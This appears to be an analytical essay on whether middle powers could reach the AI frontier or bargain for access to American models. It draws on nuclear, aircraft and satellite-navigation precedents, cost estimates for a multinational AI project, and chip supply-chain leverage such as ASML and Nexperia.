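The European Union developed its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although it could have kept using the American system, GPS, for free. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Russia revived its own system and China built one. In 2001 the Pentagon urged European defence ministers to oppose Galileo, partly because its signals might interfere with a new American military signal. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004 by changing Galileo's signals so that the United States could jam them in a war without jamming its own.

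Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began offering services in December 2016, about 17 years after European governments started planning it, and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020. Private investors were supposed to pay for much of it, but their consortium collapsed in 2007 and public funds covered the cost instead. The United States has never cut Europe off from GPS, so nobody knows how much Galileo's protection against that was worth. Galileo is still useful every day, because most phones now combine signals from several systems to find their position more reliably. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, its users relied on GPS.

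Galileo also created a new dependence. British companies had helped build it, but when Britain left the EU, it lost access to work on the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. Britain set aside £92 million to study building its own system, then dropped the plan in 2020. A middle power that joins a regional AI project should therefore ask what it would keep if it left.

| Country | What it gave up or kept | Replacement or result | Main conditions | Standing afterwards |
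|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Gave up Blue Streak, kept making warheads | Polaris | Submarines assigned to NATO, with an exception | Closest US nuclear partner, but less free to share with others |
| France | Kept its nuclear force | National weapons, later with secret US help | France refused the early terms; later help was limited | More independent, with worse access to US technology for a decade |
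| West Germany | Gave up the nuclear option | US protection and a say in NATO planning | No bomb | Alliance survived |
| Sweden | Gave up the nuclear programme | Conventional forces and civilian reactors | Peaceful use of US uranium | Little visible loss |
| Canada | Gave up the Arrow | US fighters and missiles | US control of warheads | Alliance survived, with little influence over weapons design |
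| Israel | Gave up the Lavi | F-16s and other defence projects | US aid rules and pressure over some exports | Alliance survived and arms exports grew |
| European Union | Built Galileo | Used alongside GPS | Signals adjusted to US needs | More independent, after a long wait |

### Did having a programme improve the terms?

Britain's nuclear agreement with the United States is the best evidence that nuclear capability helped a country get American assistance, because the law made progress on weapons a condition of it. France's experience shows that capability was not enough, since the White House also had to be willing to help. France had a working bomb but got very little American help for ten years because it would not accept American terms on NATO.

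Israel and West Germany gained in a different way. Washington wanted both to stop their programmes, so each could ask for something in return. Once the Lavi had flown, Israel could have continued the project, at least for a while, and it received some F-16s and more freedom to spend American aid in exchange for stopping. A country can bargain this way only if the supplier objects to its programme. Washington did not want to buy the Arrow and had little need for Canada to stop building it, so the aircraft gave Canada little bargaining power. Canada's position under the path of Soviet bombers probably did more to secure it a share of American defence production.

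These cases suggest that a national AI model would help a country negotiate with the United States if Washington wanted either to use the model or to stop it. A model that was six months behind the frontier and that Washington considered harmless might have no effect on negotiations. It would still give the country a fallback, but Britain found in 1962 that a fallback has to exist before it is needed.

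Specialising benefited Israel and Sweden, and to some extent Canada. Each country already had skilled engineers and redirected them to work that somebody would pay for. Israel had American aid and urgent military needs. Sweden continued to buy its own fighters. Canada had access to the American market. A government that cancelled an AI programme and simply saved the money would have no reason to expect the same result, and its best engineers might leave for California, as Avro's left for NASA.

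These cases are also a misleading sample, because historians write about dramatic cancellations and programmes that nearly succeeded. Few people outside Switzerland remember the P-16, a Swiss fighter that the government cancelled in 1958 before buying British ones. Countries that never began a programme leave even less of a record, though they are the closest match for most countries without frontier AI.

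Studying only the countries whose programmes succeeded can overstate the benefit of starting one. This mistake is easy to make when the best-known case is Britain, which succeeded. In a hypothetical example, 20 countries start a programme and five succeed. Four of those five get better terms from a great power, but only one of the 15 failures does. Looking only at the successes, a programme seems to give an 80% chance of better terms, but a government deciding whether to start one faces a 25% chance. If a quarter of similar countries that never tried also got better terms, the attempts had no effect on average.

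A better test would begin with every ally that considered a programme. By Gerzhoy's count, which Miller repeats, 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. To measure the value of trying, a researcher would have to compare the terms that the 12 and the other 15 received. The comparison would also have to account for the danger each country faced, because those in greater danger were more likely both to want a bomb and to get American troops.

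### How AI differs

Britain took delivery of its Polaris missiles and put them in its own submarines. It needed American parts and support, but Washington could not have made the missiles suddenly unavailable, as happened with Fable 5 one Friday evening. Israel could also have kept its F-16s flying for a while without American help. A rented AI model is therefore a riskier replacement than anything in these cases except GPS. An open-weight model is closer to a delivered missile, because the country keeps what it has downloaded.

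An AI model would lose its value sooner than Polaris did, however, and can look dated within a year. Polaris was still a serious deterrent in the 1980s, twenty years after Nassau, because the Soviet defences it had to get through changed slowly. A country that hoped to earn better terms by building its own model would face the same problem. Britain's hydrogen bomb gave lasting proof of British scientists' ability, and Britain did not have to keep proving it to Congress. A national model that impressed Washington might be ordinary within months, and the country would have to pay for another to keep its place.

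Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments. Eisenhower could share American designs once Congress allowed it, but a president who promises an ally access to a frontier model is promising something a private company owns. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes assurances harder to believe than they were for GPS, because AI companies have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. A developer could go bankrupt, raise its prices or refuse to serve an ally's army, even if the White House kept its word.

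Private ownership can also help the buyer. Here the embargo on computer sales to France is the closest match to AI, because American companies wanted the sales. In 1975 IBM learned that Control Data was negotiating with the French weapons laboratory. IBM complained that the American government had steered it away from the same business a year earlier and asked for equal treatment, which gave Washington a reason to relax the rules for both companies. In the 1990s American software companies helped to defeat export controls on strong encryption, which the government had classed as a munition. Programmers had by then spread the methods around the world, and Washington dropped most of the controls by 2000. AI companies might lobby in the same way for their foreign customers, but the largest have less reason to oppose controls on open-weight models that compete with their own.

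## What would it cost a middle power to reach the frontier?

Reaching the frontier of AI could cost about $500 billion over four years, according to *The Moonshot*, which Leicht wrote in the days after the United States restricted Fable 5. By comparison, Europe spent roughly €10 billion over two decades on its Galileo satellite navigation system. A single training run costs far less than $500 billion, but most of the money would go on the chips and people a new developer needs to work out how to train a frontier model and then keep improving it. No middle power could easily afford this alone, and a group that paid the full amount could still fail.

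### The $500 billion estimate

Leicht imagines a new company that a group of governments would own and mostly fund. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a project that the United States might oppose. He warns that his computing figures could be far off, but he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

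| Item | What the money buys | Cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Political compensation | Lower energy bills, payments to regions that host data centres, and money for people whom AI harms | 80 |
| Staff | About 3,150 people, and the company shares they would give up by joining | 65 |
| Existing AI companies | Roughly half the sector in the member countries | 25 |
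| Temporary computing power | Rented chips and government supercomputers, until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy | Electricity, grid improvements and power stations | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | American AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | | 486–511 |

Chips and data centres make up nearly three-fifths of the total. If Leicht's estimate of their cost is off by 20%, the total changes by $55–60 billion, more than he allows for buying companies and renting computing power combined. If the project could succeed with half as many chips, it would cost about $350–360 billion.

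He arrives at 3 million chips by assuming that the project needs about as much computing power as one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would have fewer customers to serve than that developer but might do more research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, around the end of 2025. A Blackwell chip does at least twice the work of an H100, so 3 million of them would give the project at least three and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI had then. That margin could shrink during the four years the project would take to build, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone.

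The price per chip is also uncertain. Leicht allows $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building. This includes a premium because the project would have little experience of building data centres and would be buying in a crowded market. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, and at that rate 5–6 gigawatts would cost $200–240 billion. But they also put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, and at that rate 3 million chips would cost only $90–150 billion. The two results are hard to reconcile, and some of Woodward and Rogoyski's figures come from a consultancy's estimates.

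Political compensation is the next largest item and the hardest to check. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes" to keep voters and industries from turning against the project. Governments might make some of these payments anyway, in which case the project's extra cost would be lower.

Halving the budget for technical staff would save only 4% of the total. Leicht allots $40 billion for 3,000 of them, or about $3.3 million per person per year, because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay partly in shares. He also sets aside about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5–8 million a year, they would cost only $3–4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion for electricity looks too low, since running 5 gigawatts for a year would cost about $3.5 billion at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Neither discrepancy changes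 the total by much more than 1%.

The project would cost about $125 billion a year for four years. That is roughly 0.5% of the combined GDP of the European Union, Canada and Australia, but between 2% and 3% of Germany's. In return, the governments would own the company and could sell part of it if it succeeded, though the chips would lose value quickly either way.

Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years if things went well, and expects it to stay useful as a frontier model for about three months. The project would then have to pay for the next model, which American companies can do with customers' money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $13 billion in August 2025. The new company would start with almost no customers outside its members' governments, so Leicht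 expects it to need subsidies, and perhaps rules that steer firms in member countries towards its models.

### Why a cheap training run does not mean a cheap programme

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. This seemed to be good news for middle powers. The abandoned diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more operations than that. The count includes both the initial training on text and the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback.

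A rough calculation shows what 10²⁶ operations would cost. Suppose a chip like the H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then:

chip-hours = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 chips according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, could complete it in about four months on these assumptions.

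However, Jupiter's owners would not know which algorithms to use. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, but the company has not disclosed which ones each Claude model uses or how much each contributes. Anthropic also believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so a newcomer would probably need more computing power for the same result. Anthropic's statement that training took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs covers only most of the year's Claude models. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have used more.

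Anthropic spends far more than these runs cost. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for answering customers' questions, but R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending alone at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, enough for about 70 such runs. Researchers have to test many ideas to find the few that work, and they use large numbers of AI agents to write the code and run the tests.

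A simple model shows how a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow a newcomer down. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress depends on both labour and computing power for research:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

A project with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of its research computing would advance at about 35% of the leader's speed. This estimate comes from a formula with assumed exponents, which Tadepalli presents as only one way to model the relationship between labour, computing and speed. Labour includes AI agents, so if weaker agents halved the project's effective labour, its speed would fall to 68% of the leader's even with equal computing power. The foreign coding agents for which Leicht budgets $3 billion are therefore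 more important than their price suggests. He notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models.

Forecasts of training costs also leave out most of this research. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or 2.4-fold a year measured from 2016. The Oxford blueprint applies the slower rate to an estimated $480 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. It projects that the leading run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion by 2028. Each figure covers one run or one cluster, so they do not contradict Leicht's $500 billion. The blueprint gives no total for a programme, and it says that staying competitive would be beyond almost any single middle power.

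Kaplan's statement suggests that many of Anthropic's training runs in 2026 cost much less than the blueprint's $1.1 billion, yet the company's total spending on computing was growing fourfold a year. The cost of the final training run has become a poor guide to a frontier developer's total spending.

Falling costs do make it easier to copy an older model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later, for anyone who had learned the methods. Several middle powers could therefore realistically aim to reach today's frontier in two years' time, but the frontier will have moved by then.

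### What national programmes have bought

Governments are already spending heavily on what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI that they control or at least host. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the think tank Center for a New American Security published in April 2026 and updated that August, lists 184 projects. About 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres, and 32% involve models. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures overstate what governments have spent, because they mix announcements with signed contracts and finished projects.

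More countries are training models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign ones. All of their models are far behind the frontier, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's open-weight models.

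South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger attempts. A group led by SK Telecom, the country's biggest mobile operator, trained it from scratch in 2025 with government support. The model has 519 billion parameters, but uses only 33 billion of them at a time, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text and code. The initial training took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. It used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-fiftieth of 10²⁶, by the standard rule of thumb of multiplying six by the active parameters and the number of tokens. Korean engineers have shown they can organise a serious training run, but at a much smaller scale than the American leaders.

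The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Its planned five-gigawatt campus would draw nearly as much power as Leicht's whole project. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Chips can also be a small part of a large budget. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud has just over 4,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost about $0.4 billion at Leicht's prices. The rest of the money presumably pays for software, services and years of operation.

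The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five would have a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan, and fewer than the 550,000 or so at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American site. Europe would import these chips and run them on electricity that costs its industry about twice the American price. Japan is investing in a few domestic models and data centres as a fallback while staying in global supply chains. The 27,500 Nvidia processors planned for its Noetra project are less than 1% of the number Leicht wants.

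Most of these projects still depend on American companies. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but such projects can still rely on foreign hardware. The partners listed for A.X K1 are all Korean and include a chip designer, yet the group trained the model on Nvidia's chips. CNAS notes that governments building national data centres to escape American cloud companies often become dependent on American hardware instead.

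These results are strong evidence that a few hundred million dollars is far too little for a middle power to reach the frontier. Critics of sovereign AI often go further and treat them as proof that a middle power cannot reach it. But the results are weaker evidence against Leicht's plan, because no middle power has yet put hundreds of billions behind one developer.

### Obstacles that money does not remove

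Chips are the most obvious problem, because the US government could require Nvidia to get a licence to sell them. Leicht finds it hard to believe that an administration willing to restrict frontier models would let allies buy unlimited chips to build their own. Allies could even get worse treatment than China. One American argument for selling chips to China is that a ban would push Chinese companies to make better ones, and few officials have that worry about allies such as Canada.

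Nvidia's interest in selling to as many customers as possible would help the project, and Leicht thinks the company has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. American officials might also consider the project harmless, at least until it began to succeed. They could then stop sales, after the members had spent most of their money. Leicht suggests that the members deter this by threatening to withhold parts that the American chip industry needs. Even if American officials allowed the sales, the project would have to compete for scarce chips. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint on new computing capacity in 2026.

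The project would also need people who have recently trained frontier models. The Oxford blueprint is optimistic about recruiting them because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone who left Toronto or Paris for California twenty years ago, so it shows how many people a government could approach rather than how many would come. The count is also based on citations, but the most useful recruits might be engineers who have published little because their employers keep their methods secret.

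Leicht wants former employees of American laboratories partly because they would bring what they know. He calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", and expects it to become less effective as companies restrict what each employee can see. High pay would not guarantee success either. Meta had plenty of money and chips and offered top researchers enormous salaries, but still struggled to reach the frontier. xAI, the company behind Grok, built one of the world's largest computing clusters and now rents it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

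Washington could also retaliate in other areas, such as trade or defence. This threat would divide the members. Poland depends on American troops and has just bought Palantir's Maven, so it has more to lose than Ireland, although both would take part through the European Union. New data centres or an exemption from export controls might also tempt a country to leave. If a project had six members, each with an independent 95% chance of staying for four years, the chance that all six would stay would be 74%. One departure would probably make others more likely.

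Leicht proposes that members hand over most of their contributions of money, staff and infrastructure access at the start, on terms that prevent them from taking these back. A country that left would also lose its stake in the company. These terms would discourage departures but make parliaments more reluctant to approve joining.

### Is a fast follower worth paying for?

A government could instead fund a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. Leicht thinks this would be strategically pointless as a response to a cut-off. He argues that if the United States keeps its best models secret because they have become decisive for security and the economy, a follower cannot study or distil them, and a second-rate model will not protect the country. If the United States keeps selling access, the country can buy better models than its own developer makes.

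He adds that following could become harder over time, because the leaders would keep their best coding agents for their own research. The Oxford blueprint also argues that following is cheap only at first, because the leaders earn money they can reinvest, firms that use older models lose efficiency, and the government has to keep subsidising the follower.

Leicht accepts that a follower would slightly weaken American companies' bargaining power, give the country secure models for work that does not need the best ones, and let firms train models on data they do not want to share. He favours encouraging such companies through ordinary economic policy, as long as nobody mistakes them for a replacement for frontier access.

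His argument is persuasive about the two cases he describes, but a government has to choose before it knows which one it will face. Access could also fail partially, if Washington withheld only the newest models or cut a country off for six weeks. Like any second supplier, a follower would help in these cases only if its models were better than the open-weight ones, and most national models today are not.

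Guy Ward-Jackson, who writes as guywj, objects to a different part of Leicht's essay. He largely accepts the price of reaching the frontier and does not defend fast followers, but he wants governments to have an option between spending $500 billion and doing nothing. He suggests that middle powers first form a coalition to bargain jointly for access to American models, using the parts of the AI supply chain they control. If they secured access, they would save the $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, they would have learned, without spending much, that they could not have held a far more expensive project together. If it held together but failed to secure access, it could start building its own models.

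This order is sensible, but waiting has drawbacks that Ward-Jackson says little about. If American laboratories are becoming more secretive, researchers who leave them in 2029 may bring less useful knowledge than those who leave in 2027. The project would also start further behind if the leading laboratories were using their own models to speed up research.

### The break-even probability

The formula for the cost of abstention can also show how likely success must be before trying is worthwhile. F is again the value of reaching the frontier, and A the value of spending the money on alternatives, here data centres for open-weight models, cyber defences and training in the use of AI. M is the average value of the other two outcomes, becoming a fast follower and failing. All three leave out the $500 billion itself, because the members spend it in every case. If p is the probability of success,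 trying breaks even when:

p × F + (1 − p) × M = A

which gives:

p = (A − M) ÷ (F − M)

The following amounts are invented, and they include a money value for security and independence, which nobody can reliably measure. Suppose reaching the frontier is worth $2,500 billion to the members and the alternatives are worth $600 billion. Becoming a fast follower is worth $400 billion, and failing outright is worth $200 billion. An attempt that misses the frontier is equally likely to end in either, so its average value, M, is $300 billion. Trying then breaks even with the alternatives at a 13.6% chance of success.

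| Assumption | F ($bn) | M ($bn) | A ($bn) | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,500 | 300 | 600 | 13.6% |
| A fast follower is worth no more than failure | 2,500 | 200 | 600 | 17.4% |
| A fast follower is worth $800 billion | 2,500 | 500 | 600 | 5.0% |
| The frontier is worth less | 1,500 | 300 | 600 | 25.0% |
| The frontier is worth more | 5,000 | 300 | 600 | 6.4% |
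| The alternatives are worth more | 2,500 | 300 | 900 | 27.3% |

If Leicht is right that a fast follower is useless, the project needs a 17.4% chance of success instead of 13.6%. The required chance depends more on how much good the money could do elsewhere. A country with few data centres and weak cyber defences could do a lot of good with its share, so it should require a higher chance of success than a country that has already dealt with both.

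Several things must go right for the project to succeed. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the US government allows the chip sales, a 60% chance that enough experienced researchers join, a 70% chance that the members stay together, and a 50% chance that the team then reaches the frontier. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 14.7% chance of success, just above the break-even point in the starting case. If the chance of getting the chips were only 60%, the chance of success would fall to 12.6%, and the project would no longer be worth attempting.

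The members could improve their prospects by stopping early if the early results were bad. In the starting case, committing all the money at once has an expected value of about $623 billion, compared with $600 billion for the alternatives. Suppose they instead begin by spending $50 billion to find out whether they can get the chips and the researchers. If they can get both, which has a 42% chance, they carry on. Otherwise they spend the remaining $450 billion on the alternatives, which are worth $540 billion at that level of spending. This raises the expected value to about $763 billion.

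This calculation assumes that the first stage settles both questions for good, but Washington could license chips for a pilot and then refuse them for the full project. The option to stop early also conflicts with Leicht's remedy for defection, because members who can withdraw most of their money if the first stage fails can also withdraw it when the United States offers them a better deal.

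## What bargaining power can a country have without its own frontier model?

A country without a frontier model can still bargain for access to one if it has something the producer states need. Several middle powers do, mostly in the chip industry. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect such assets to be valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. So far, though, even the Netherlands, which has the strongest bargaining position, has had little visible effect on American decisions. These assets are probably more useful for making a deal attractive than for making a threat.

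### What middle powers have to offer

The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, about 70 a year, according to Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Chipmakers rely on these machines for the most advanced chips. Each machine's light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. ASML began investing in the technology in about 1996, and chipmakers first used it for mass production around 2019. A rival could probably move faster now that ASML has shown the method works, but would still need many years. China had a prototype by December 2025, but it was not yet commercially viable, according to ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck*.

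If the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering its chipmaking machines, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, because they buy most of them. American AI companies would notice later, when the supply of chips stopped growing. ASML and its suppliers would lose income immediately. ASML paid its suppliers €16 billion in 2024, and most of that went to companies in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

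South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The American company Micron makes it too, although Brause and Mulani call the market a duopoly in *Visions of Sovereign AI*. Micron could not quickly replace both Korean companies, since a new memory factory takes years to build, but Washington could help it expand. If South Korea halted deliveries, it would lose some of its most valuable exports and strain the alliance that protects it from North Korea.

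Japan supplies silicon wafers, specialised chemicals and production equipment, and in 2019 it used this position against South Korea, restricting exports of chipmaking chemicals during a dispute over wartime forced labour. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Korean factories kept running, and some Japanese producers permanently lost business. Chemicals are easier to replace than lithography machines, but a customer of either has good reason to look for another supplier after one threat.

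Canada, Norway and Australia can offer land and electricity for data centres. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* reports that companies such as Anthropic are keen to build in Australia, partly because it is far from Iranian missiles and drones, and argues that hosting the training of models would make the Americans need Australia as much as Australia needs them. This seems optimistic, because a company that dislikes Australia's terms can build in another country. The host has more bargaining power once a company has billions of dollars tied up there, but a government that cut off a data centre's electricity would deter later investors. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If so, hosts should settle their terms while companies are still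 choosing sites.

Germany and Japan have decades of data from factories and machines, which developers want for industrial AI. According to Brookings, others could not easily reproduce this data. However, once a country has shared its data, it can no longer bargain by withholding it, because it cannot take back what a model has already learned. American developers could also collect data from new factories at home, though building them would take years.

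Governments also have bargaining power because they buy technology and decide who may sell it in their markets. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. European institutions have barely used their own purchasing for this purpose. Under the European Commission's proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded a group that campaigns for European technology, says the Commission weakened the plan under American pressure. Excluding American suppliers would also leave some officials with worse tools, and Leicht jokes that French civil servants struggle even to log in to a home-grown version of Zoom.

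The replacement times in the table are rough judgements, and they assume that the producer state is determined to find a substitute.

| Asset | Producer state's dependence | Time to replace | Main cost of using the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Very high for the newest chips | A decade or so | Collapse of ASML's sales, American retaliation |
| South Korean memory | High | Several years | Lost exports, strain on the alliance |
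| Japanese materials and equipment | High for some products | One to ten years, depending on the product | Customers switch for good |
| Sites and energy | Moderate | Months before construction, years afterwards | Loss of future investment |
| Industrial data | Low today, possibly higher later | Years | Slower adoption at home |
| Procurement and market access | Moderate for the EU, low for one small country | Depends on growth in other markets | Worse tools, possible tariffs |

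### Why the Dutch could not use ASML against Washington

From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China some of ASML's older machines, called DUV immersion machines. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both countries about these talks. The Dutch should have had a lot of influence in them if controlling a chokepoint provides it.

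The American and Dutch governments made an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch imposed export controls that June. The Dutch then gave ASML licences to keep shipping some machines until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. In October 2023 Washington stopped waiting for Dutch rules and claimed authority over some less advanced ASML machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024.

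The delay is weak evidence of a Dutch success, because Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The Dutch also revoked some licences soon after Washington learned about the shipments. The former American officials said they had held back mainly because President Biden wanted good relations with allies. Some had also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

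Dependence on American parts in large part limits the bargaining power that the Netherlands gets from ASML's EUV machines. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. An American regulation, the foreign direct product rule, lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries, the United States could withhold what ASML needs to build the machines.

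ASML and the Dutch government also wanted different things. The government was surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China, and Mark Rutte, then prime minister, reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive in person. When American officials complained, the chief executive blamed the government. A minister who wanted to threaten to cut off sales would therefore need the cooperation of a company with strong commercial reasons to continue them.

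Washington could also retaliate outside the chip industry. Brookings expects that even a cautious coalition of middle powers could face new licence conditions on AI chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through military alliances. It advises middle powers not to use their chip assets as threats, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

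Dylan concludes that a middle power needs an asset the great power cannot easily replace, must lose less than the great power if supplies stop, and must withstand retaliation long enough to matter. The Netherlands meets only the first condition. The interviews may slightly understate Dutch influence, because former officials have little reason to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch never threatened to stop supplies, so nobody knows how Washington would have responded.

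### What happened at Nexperia

The Netherlands took a drastic step against China in 2025. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia sells simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Karremans acted under a 1952 law that had never been used before. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says Nexperia's chief executive had improperly moved assets, money and technology to a foreign company.

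New American restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which would have covered Nexperia, had helped to cause the crisis. The company had promised the Dutch government to change how it was run but did not, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. In a separate case brought by some of Nexperia's managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put the shares under independent management.

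China responded in October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The ban hurt quickly because Nexperia sent most of its European-made chips to China for packaging, the last stage before sale. Nicolaci da Costa's *The Netherlands takes a big step to defuse its dispute with China* reports that car plants around the world faced shutdowns. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, less than two months after issuing it. By then China had started to let chips out again, as it had promised in a trade deal with the United States to which the Netherlands was not a party.

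The Dutch still got part of what they wanted, because the court's measures remained in force after the minister retreated. The fight has since damaged both sides. Nexperia's Dutch business stopped sending wafers to its Chinese operations, and Wingtech reported a loss of 406 million yuan for the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* reported that a Chinese court then froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or pay penalties of up to €300 million. The officials the court appointed are now looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials have proposed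 splitting off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company.

Nexperia is an imperfect test of bargaining power because the Dutch government was trying to keep technology in Europe and did not ask China for anything in return for supplies. But the case shows that legal control over a company may be worth little when another country hosts one stage of production. It also suggests that a government should find out who would run short first, since European carmakers needed the chips within weeks and Beijing could wait.

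### Offering something in return for access

If threats are this hard to carry out, a middle power could offer its assets as part of a bargain. Leicht wants governments to negotiate national agreements with American developers that set terms for public bodies and private firms. Countries could combine these agreements with new data centres at home and rented computing power abroad. He thinks buyers face three risks of increasing severity:

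- The developer raises prices or offers weaker models. Buyers can protect themselves by building software that works with several models.
- The developer cuts back supply because it wants scarce chips for something else. Buying from data centres in several countries reduces this danger.
- The supply stops completely. A country can keep secure computers for its most sensitive work and share a second-tier developer such as Mistral with its allies, but Leicht accepts that it cannot avoid this risk entirely.

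The United States Studies Centre in Sydney has proposed an approach it calls "sovereignty through managed dependence", in a paper of that name. Its article *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues that Australia should press for trusted allies to get priority access to the most powerful models. Britain is reportedly seeking a list of approved countries.

A developer cannot guarantee a country access to its models, because its own government may forbid it. The June 2026 restrictions cut off institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered them Mythos. EuroStack, the group Caffarra founded, doubts that any promise of access in return for cheap energy or building permits would survive an American executive order. A data centre in Sydney would not solve this, because its American operator would still have to obey American law. An agreement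 between governments would be better, though Leicht notes that Britain's technology deal with the United States has stalled.

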